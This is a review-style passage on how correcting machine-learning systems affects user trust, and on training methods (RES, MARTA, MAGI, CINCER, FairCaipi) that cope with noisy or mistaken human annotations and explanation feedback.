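In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested how correcting a system affects users' trust in it. They had 153 crowd workers review 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. About half of the workers only said whether the system was right. The others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this second group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it "updated". In fact, the researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance. Over three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

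Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it improved after they corrected it. Instead, people who corrected the system's boxes trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who didn't, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The effects were modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates. People did notice whether the system was getting better or worse, so they hadn't missed the improvement. Both groups saw the same boxes, so the system's performance did not justify the difference between them.

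The people who corrected boxes differed from the others both in editing the boxes and in believing that the system was learning from them. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), by the same researchers, separated these two factors. Its first experiment had 107 participants and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some participants edited boxes and others only judged them, and the researchers told half of each group that the system was updating. They reused data from 2020 for two of the four combinations, so the experiment is only partly a new test.

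In the 2020 experiment, according to the abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". The new experiment didn't vary accuracy, and its tests gave different results.

| Effect of correcting boxes on | 2020 study (153 people) | First experiment of 2026 (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | Lower (p < 0.01) | Not significant (p = 0.050) |
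| Trust | Lower (p < 0.01) | Not significant |
| Perceived change in the system | Not significant | More negative (p < 0.05) |

The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if correcting had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if this chance is below 0.05. The only significant effect in the newer experiment is on perceived change, the one outcome where the older study found none. Its reported test statistic is 3.95, barely above the significance threshold of about 3.93. The statistic for perceived accuracy is 3.71, so the two results are almost equally strong, and it would be a mistake to treat only the first as a real effect.

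The newer experiment doesn't refute the older one either, because a study of 107 people has only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a drop in trust as large as the one correcting caused in 2020. Correcting obvious errors probably lowers people's opinion of a system somewhat, but the 2026 abstract overstates the evidence.

### Editing the words behind a classification

The other two experiments in the 2026 extension are closer to explanatory interactive learning. Participants read textbook passages that a simple classifier had labelled as history or computer science, and saw the five words that contributed most to each label. One group gave no feedback. Another corrected wrong labels and rated how relevant the words were. A third group also replaced and reordered the words. After exclusions, one experiment had 144 crowd workers and the other had 94 computing students. The classifier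 was 80% accurate throughout.

Editing the words had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy or the perceived relevance of the explanations in either experiment. Participants in every group, including those who gave no feedback, thought the classifier became more accurate from the first round to the last, although it did not. In the face experiment, participants had wrongly thought the system was getting worse.

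The students also rated the explanations as more relevant by the last round. The researchers suggest that the students may have adjusted their ideas to fit the classifier's reasoning. This would be a problem for explanatory interactive learning, because people who grow used to a model's reasons will find less to correct. Some of these reasons were certainly wrong, because the researchers had deliberately made the classifier treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of a history text. They do not report how often the students removed these words, which would have shown whether growing approval made them worse at correcting the model.

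### Explanations with and without a way to respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues varied explanations and feedback separately in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020). In each of two experiments, 180 crowd workers reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. The classifier was 76.5% accurate in one experiment and 94.4% in the other. Half of the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted. Participants either gave no feedback, corrected or confirmed the labels, or named the three words that the classifier should use. The table shows the share who agreed that they would trust the classifier with their boss's emails.

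| Classifier and display | No feedback | Labels | Important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no explanation | 57% | 73% | 77% |
| Weak, explanation | 30% | 38% | 45% |
| Strong, no explanation | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Strong, explanation | 73% | 77% | 83% |

With the weak classifier, giving feedback significantly raised trust and seeing explanations significantly lowered it. Explanations without any way to respond were the worst combination, and 73% of that group expected the classifier to be frustrating. With the strong classifier, the effect of feedback depended on whether people saw explanations. Naming words without seeing an explanation lowered trust from 90% to 63%, the only statistically significant difference between two individual groups. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why the model needs it. Each group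 had only about 30 people, so one person's answer changes a percentage by about three points.

Participants never saw the classifier change, but the researchers later applied each person's feedback to it. The weak classifier's accuracy rose to an average of 83.6% with label feedback and 86.2% with word feedback. The strong classifier gained only 0.7 points from labels and 1.4 from words. The extra trust in the weak classifier was therefore reasonable as a forecast, although participants had no evidence for it at the time.

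Seeing explanations changed the improvement from people's feedback by less than 0.2 points, so it did not make the feedback more useful. This counts against Kulesza and colleagues' claim that people give better feedback when they can see why a model made a prediction. However, people using their email sorter could also choose which messages to label.

### Memorable errors, high hopes and customising

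Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting an error makes it more memorable. Fixing a wrong box took longer than confirming a right one, so people who made corrections may have remembered the system as less accurate than it was. The newer face experiment offers some support, because its only significant effect came from editing boxes, not from believing that the system was updating. But nobody tested what participants remembered, and annoyance at the extra work would produce the same result.

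Some evidence also counts against memory as the explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that participants who named important words for the weak classifier rated its accuracy lower than those who gave no feedback. They had to name words for every email, whether or not the classifier had sorted it correctly, so their extra effort wasn't limited to errors. Thinking carefully about what a model should use may be enough to make people notice its faults.

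These same participants may have trusted the weak classifier more because they hoped it would improve. About 76% of those who named words expected it to do better on new emails, compared with 47% of those who gave no feedback. Even 47% is high for a model that had received nothing to learn from. One participant explained that "these programs get better as they function". Only 13% of the people who gave no feedback pointed out that the classifier had no way to improve.

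Expectations may also explain why Smith-Renner and colleagues found a rise in trust while Honeycutt and colleagues, in the 2020 face study, found a fall. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the classifier with future emails, when those who had given feedback believed it was about to be used but had not yet seen the result. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system "performs reliably", after people had watched it continue to make errors through two supposed updates. Correcting a model could lower people's opinion of its past performance while raising their hopes for its future performance, and the effect a study finds would then depend on the wording and timing of its question. This explanation fits the results for the weak classifier but not the strong one, where naming words without an explanation reduced trust.

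The 2026 extension gives more weight to whether the feedback is objective or subjective. A box is either on a face or not, so moving it means correcting a faulty system's mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history text, so choosing them may feel more like customising the system to match their own judgement. The paper cites earlier studies in which people preferred systems they could adjust, such as a tool that recommends academic papers.

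They acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within one experiment. The text task also showed reasons for each label, whereas a box around a face is part of the answer. Smith-Renner and colleagues' results also fit this theory poorly, because naming important words is as subjective as editing a list of them, yet it lowered the perceived accuracy of the weak classifier. The idea remains plausible and would matter in practice. Marking a grey square beside a digit is much like deleting a wrong box, so people who correct shortcuts in images might lose trust in a model while people who adjust their own email folders do not.

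### Whether trust changes the next correction

Explanatory interactive learning takes place over repeated rounds, so a change in trust during one round can affect the reliability of feedback in the next. Someone who trusts a model too much will confirm wrong reasons, and someone who trusts it too little may mark sound reasons as wrong or give up. A loss of trust could therefore improve corrections in early rounds, when the model makes many errors, but make them worse in later rounds, when most of its reasons are right.

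No study seems to have measured the whole sequence, in which correcting a model affects trust and trust affects the quality of later corrections. Beck and colleagues come closest to measuring the last step. They found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors in its suggestions, and this link remained after they accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But they measured a general attitude to AI rather than trust in a particular model, and participants corrected figures rather than explanations.

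In another experiment, the examples people corrected first affected their later corrections. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, had 605 people "train" a dog-breed classifier by confirming or changing its labels on 25 images. After a pretend update, everyone checked its labels on 25 more images drawn in the same way. People who had trained it only on low-confidence images changed 22% of these labels, compared with 11% for those who had seen only high-confidence images. The first group also trusted the classifier less (5.23 versus 5.89 on a seven-point scale).

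Active learning favours examples the model is unsure about, so it may teach people to distrust a model that works well on ordinary cases. In this experiment, however, the distrust may have been justified. Iuzzolino and colleagues set the classifier's error rate for each image from how often people had misjudged it in an earlier study, which implies that about 18% to 29% of the labels were wrong, depending on the breeds. People who changed only 11% of the labels must have left many errors in place. The researchers do not report whether the changes were right, and they treat a changed label as a sign of distrust, so the experiment can't show that distrust caused better corrections.

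Trust questionnaires may not be sensitive enough to settle the matter, since Pesenti and colleagues found almost identical ratings of the model among groups whose corrections differed slightly. The face-box experiments may already contain a better measure. Participants estimated the system's accuracy after each round, and the researchers recorded whether they judged each image correctly. The researchers used the judgment records only to exclude people who scored below 75%, but comparing them with the accuracy estimates could show whether people who gave the system a lower estimate after one round caught more of its errors in the next.

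## Methods that allow for unreliable corrections

Some training methods allow for people who draw loosely, disagree or make mistakes, but each method assumes something about how people go wrong. A method that handles sloppy outlines well may do nothing about a person who marks the wrong object. The worst-case guarantees of Bar Oz and colleagues don't require such an assumption, but their software has to discard everything it has learned whenever it makes too many mistakes.

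### Loose outlines and missing regions

People rarely follow an object's edge exactly, and they tend to stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an annotator who circles several wildflowers to show that a photograph is of wild nature, but misses one. If the software treats everything unmarked as irrelevant, it will penalise the network for using the missed flower.

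Their loss avoids this by ignoring unmarked pixels. The annotator can mark pixels that should matter (*F* = 1) and pixels that should not (*C* = 1). Let *H* = *F* − *C*, which is 1, −1 or, for an unmarked pixel, 0. The part of the loss that deals with explanations is then

$$
\max\{0,\ \lVert (\hat{M} - H)\odot U \rVert - \alpha\} \;+\; d\big(M \odot U,\ h(F,C)\odot U\big).
$$

*M* is the network's saliency map, and $\hat{M}$ is the same map with highlighted pixels set to 1 and the rest to −1. *U* is 1 at marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, so unmarked pixels are excluded. The method does not penalize disagreement within the margin α. The function *h* blurs the marks, so a pixel near the edge of an outline gets a target between 0 and 1, and *d* measures the distance between the network's map and these blurred targets. One version of the method uses a fixed blur and the other learns it.

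Gao and colleagues had people mark 1,600 photographs for each of two tasks, telling men from women and telling natural scenes from urban ones. They trained on only 100 photographs per task. GRADIA and HAICS are earlier methods that treat the marks as accurate. Overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) between the saliency maps and people's marks on test images.

| | Men or women: accuracy | Overlap | Nature or city: accuracy | Overlap |
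|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 68.4% | 0.14 | 93.4% | 0.39 |
| GRADIA | 70.0% | 0.17 | 95.0% | 0.40 |
| HAICS | 69.3% | 0.18 | 94.9% | 0.41 |
| RES, fixed blur | 71.3% | 0.23 | 95.9% | 0.46 |
| RES, learned blur | 70.4% | 0.24 | 95.5% | 0.45 |

With the fixed blur, RES was about one point more accurate than the better of the two literal methods. The difference mattered more when marks were scarce. On the first task, with only 10 or 20 training photographs, the literal methods could be less accurate than training without marks, while RES still improved accuracy. That makes sense, because random errors are less likely to average out over so few marks.

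It is less clear which part of the method helped. Results changed little across the margins Gao and colleagues tried, so the allowance for disagreement is probably not the main cause of the improvement. They also didn't measure how wrong the marks were.

Ignoring unmarked pixels also has a drawback. The loss does not penalize the model for using a shortcut that nobody has marked, so a person has to notice a shortcut before RES can remove it.

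Doctors' boxes have a different flaw. A box around diseased tissue usually includes a lot of healthy tissue. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained networks on chest x-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists. They merged all the boxes on an image into one mask, took the most strongly highlighted half of the saliency map, and set the loss to the share of that half that fell outside the mask. If 60% falls inside, the loss is 0.4, whether the highlights fill the boxes or touch only one corner of them.

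Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks, covering seven diseases, eight versions of the loss and four penalty weights. In the example they show, for fluid around the lungs, peak accuracy was about 1% lower than with ordinary training. Heavier penalties moved more of the total highlighting into the boxes, but the share of the strongest highlights inside the boxes fell, even though the loss directly rewards that share. Faruqui and Dubey describe this as a trade-off between broad and concentrated maps, which doesn't really explain why rewarding the share more heavily should lower it. They didn't test a stricter loss that demands full overlap, so the gain from accepting partial coverage is unknown.

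Merging boxes relies on every box containing some disease. If one radiologist boxes healthy tissue by mistake, the whole box goes into the mask. A majority vote would drop it, but would also drop a real abnormality that only one radiologist saw. Among the pathologists grading prostate cancer, most of the pixels marked for rare features came from only one person, so the choice between merging and voting can determine whether a rare feature is kept.

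### Weighing several people's answers

A vote counts everyone equally, but some people are right more often than others. Suppose a saliency map highlights a coloured patch beside a skin lesion, and three people say whether the patch is a wrong reason. Mei is right 90% of the time, and Sam and Lena are each right 60% of the time. If Mei says the patch is a wrong reason and the other two say it is fine, Mei loses the vote.

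Now weigh the answers by reliability. If the patch is a wrong reason, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, because Mei has to be right and the others wrong. If the patch is fine, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Mei is right is

$$
\frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 0.8 .
$$

In effect, each answer gets a weight of ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), where *r* is the person's reliability. Mei's weight is 2.20, and Sam's and Lena's together come to 0.81. If Sam and Lena were each right 75% of the time, their combined weight would equal Mei's. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their answers are still useful, even if the errors are deliberate. But a saboteur who answers honestly except on a few chosen images would keep a high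 weight.

Nobody knows these reliabilities in advance, so the software has to estimate them. In *MARTA* (2021), Arous, Dolamic and colleagues do this for crowd workers who label a text and pick out the sentences that justify the label. The software repeats three steps until the estimates settle:

1. Estimate the right labels and the important sentences from the workers' answers, weighted by reliability, and from the model's own predictions.
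2. Re-estimate each worker's reliability from how well their answers match those estimates.
3. Retrain the model on the new estimates.

MARTA also keeps track of how much evidence supports each reliability score, so a short lucky streak counts for less than a long good record. In a simplified version that starts every worker with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer, someone with two right answers out of two scores 3/4, and someone with 90 out of 100 scores 91/102, or 0.89.

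Arous and colleagues tested the method on answers from real workers. In one task, 58 workers judged whether Wikipedia articles described technologies that companies commonly use. In the other, 449 workers judged whether Amazon reviews were about books.

| | Wikipedia: accuracy | F1 | Amazon: accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method on each measure | 88.2% | 0.62 | 95.2% | 0.95 |
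| MARTA | 88.6% | 0.68 | 96.0% | 0.96 |

The gain in F1 on Wikipedia is worthwhile, but the accuracy gains are tiny. Only 17% of the articles were about such technologies, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be 83% accurate. The Amazon test set had about 100 reviews, so the accuracy gain there amounts to less than one review, although Arous and colleagues averaged it over ten runs.

MARTA showed much larger gains over its own network trained without the workers' reasons or reliability scores, improving accuracy by 23% on Wikipedia and 12.5% on Amazon. The researchers credit the weighting, but this comparison can't separate the benefit of weighting workers from the benefit of having their reasons at all. A fairer test would train the same network on reasons chosen by majority vote. The method also needs some labels known to be right. On the Wikipedia task, it did better than the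 simpler network only when at least 30% of the labels came from experts.

*MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses medical images that several people have outlined. Some annotators tend to draw larger outlines than others, and not everyone marks every image. MAGI learns a description of each annotator's style and uses it to generate the outline that person would have drawn, including on images they never saw. Hospitals may not record who drew which outline, so MAGI also matches each real outline to the most similar generated one.

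On lung scans, MAGI reached an accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 67.4% for outlines combined by consensus and 66.4% for no outlines. On pancreas scans, the figures were 90.0%, 88.8% and 85.1%. The pancreas test set had at most 281 scans, so MAGI classified no more than four more scans correctly than consensus did. RES with a fixed blur came within half a percentage point of MAGI on both tasks without modelling any annotator's style. The results table lists the same five pancreas scores for HAICS and a quite different method, which looks like a copying error.

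There is a more basic problem with how MAGI weighs annotators. Its loss for explanations is

$$
\sum_u w_u \lVert \hat{E}_u - M \rVert_1, \qquad \sum_u w_u = 1,
$$

where $\hat{E}_u$ is the outline generated for annotator *u*, *M* is the network's saliency map and $w_u$ is the annotator's weight. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum small. Zhang and colleagues intend the weights to favour annotators with less noise. But if the weights can't be negative, the sum is smallest when all the weight goes to whoever's outlines best match the network's current map. If the network relies on a shortcut, that could be the annotator who wrongly included the shortcut. They don't report the weights the software learned, so it is unclear how often this happens.

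### Mistakes that everyone shares

Reliability weighting can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose Mei, Sam and Lena check 100 explanations of correctly labelled digits, and 40 of the explanations highlight the grey square. Mei marks the square as an error every time, while Sam and Lena confirm all 40 explanations because the labels are right. All three agree on the other 60. If the software starts from the majority view, it will rate Sam and Lena as always right and Mei as right only 60% of the time, so it will give less weight to Mei's corrections even though only she noticed the shortcut.

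Checking people against known labels doesn't solve this, because all three people would get every label right. MARTA gives each worker a single score for labels and reasons together, so good labelling could increase the influence of someone who never looks at the explanation. Examples with reasons known to be wrong would help, but someone has to find or plant them first.

Another approach is to ask annotators to recheck suspicious labels. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) describes CINCER, a method that finds a new example whose label seems suspicious and shows it to the annotator with an earlier example that conflicts with it. The annotator can relabel either one. Earlier methods checked only the new example, so a wrong label that they missed stayed in the training data permanently.

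CINCER cleans labels, but the idea also applies to corrections. If one mask marks the bar through a 7 as evidence and another marks it as irrelevant, the software could show both images and have the annotator choose which mask to keep. This would catch slips and inconsistencies, but it is poorly suited to mistakes that someone makes every time, because if nobody ever marks the grey square, for example, no two masks conflict. The CINCER experiments used random errors in 20% of the labels and left systematic errors for later work.

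An outside measure can sometimes reveal a consistent mistake in user feedback. *FairCaipi* (2023) adapts the counterexample method of Teso and Kersting to make models fairer. The user corrects predictions and explanations, and the software reports how the changes affect measures of bias. In simulations, this produced models that were fairer and predicted better than those from a standard method that reweights the training data. The paper also reports that the approach can detect bias in the human feedback. For example, if a group's acceptance rate falls after a round of corrections, those corrections are worth rechecking.

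Such a check finds only the biases that its measures cover, and it works only if users accept those measures. Taka and colleagues' users saw graphs of this kind, but the loan model that combined their feedback still became less even between age groups. Satriani and colleagues have since applied the counterexample method to bias in photographs, also without live users.

Some newer work avoids human mistakes by dropping human masks. *From Attribution to Action* trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker learns to pick a region *M*(*x*) of each image *x* that makes this difference as large as possible:

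$$
f_y(x \odot M(x)) - f_y(x \odot (1 - M(x))).
$$

Here $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the right label. A good mask keeps the parts the classifier needs and leaves out the rest. A further term favours small masks. The classifier then learns to match its saliency maps to the masks. The paper reports better accuracy than six other methods on two image collections, including on kinds of image not in the training data.

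This training could easily go wrong on the digits with grey squares. The square is small and is enough to give the right label, so it is close to an ideal mask by this standard. Both networks would then use the square as a shortcut. The masker learns from the same data as the classifier, whereas people were asked for feedback because they know things the data leave out.

### Real marks, few real users

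Most of these methods have met human marks, but not people who are correcting a model.

| Method | Who supplied the feedback | Where the mistakes came from | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RES | People outlining photographs | The people themselves | Marks are roughly right, with loose edges and gaps |
| Faruqui and Dubey | Radiologists | The radiologists themselves | Every box contains some disease |
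| MARTA | Crowd workers | The workers themselves | Each person errs at a steady rate, independently of the others |
| MAGI | Radiologists and existing outlines | A program that altered the edges | Each annotator has a consistent style |
| Label cleaning (CINCER) | Labels only | A program that made random errors | Wrong answers conflict with right ones |
| FairCaipi | A simulated user | The simulation | Biased corrections show up in a fairness measure |

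The annotators in the first four rows marked images or texts to train a model but did not judge its explanations. A saliency map, by contrast, can lead everyone who sees it to the same mistake, which breaks MARTA's assumption of independent errors. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* built RES into an interactive tool and noted in 2023 that nobody had tested such training methods with people in their own workflow. The tool can draw masks automatically to reduce its dependence on human marks.

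### Safeguards in the interface

An interface can prevent some mistakes before they reach the training data. The best-tested safeguard is to ask people for a reason along with their answer. For *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu et al. collected more than 10,000 judgments of how relevant web pages were to a search topic. Asking for a rationale made the judgments more reliable and, after some practice, took workers almost no extra time. This result concerns labels, but a project can also inspect the reasons when two people disagree about a correction.

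More targeted questions could also help. An interface could let people say "use less" as well as "ignore", which would suit many of the comments on Ghai and colleagues' income model. It could also ask for second opinions only on images that people find difficult. In the face experiments of Pesenti and colleagues, most of the damage to correct boxes happened on difficult images, so rechecking those would catch more errors than rechecking a random sample. Neither idea seems to have been properly tested.

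Asking people to confirm earlier corrections filters out some mistaken corrections but also discards some valid ones. Suppose a person marks a sound reason as wrong 10% of the time and catches a wrong reason 80% of the time. If the software accepts a correction only when two independent judgments agree, false alarms fall from 10% to 1%, but the share of wrong reasons caught also falls, from 80% to 64%. This is often worthwhile, since missing some shortcuts at random usually harms a model less than penalizing its use of good evidence. The same person's second judgment is rarely independent of the first, so a different person should do the checking where possible.

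A system can show users the effect of a change before they accept it, but the evidence from users is discouraging. Wu and colleagues' participants saw previews based on 100 reviews, and their edits didn't improve results on new reviews. When accuracy is near 80%, an estimate from 100 reviews has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a preview needs more data. It also needs data in which the model's shortcut no longer gives the right answer, or it will encourage users to keep the shortcut.

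A correction can supply part of that test. When someone marks the grey square, the software could randomise the marked pixels in held-out images and check whether the predictions change. If they don't, the model probably wasn't relying on the square and the saliency map was misleading. If they do, the software has found images on which to test the repair. A change alone wouldn't prove that the person was right, because scrambling the strokes of a 7 would also change predictions.

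Software can also ask for fewer corrections. Teso and Kersting already request them only when the model is right for the wrong reason, because a label isn't enough in that case. Corrections help less as a model improves. They barely improved Smith-Renner and colleagues' strong email classifier, and in the face task they would have done more harm than good once about three quarters of the boxes were right. A system should therefore ask less often as the model improves, provided it measures improvement on data where known shortcuts don't work.

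These safeguards can be at odds with treating users well. Teso and colleagues repeat a principle from Kulesza and colleagues that a system should always honour feedback, because people may stop giving it if they are ignored. Reliability weighting breaks this principle because it discounts some corrections without users being told. CINCER is easier to reconcile with it, because the annotator sees the conflict and decides what to change.
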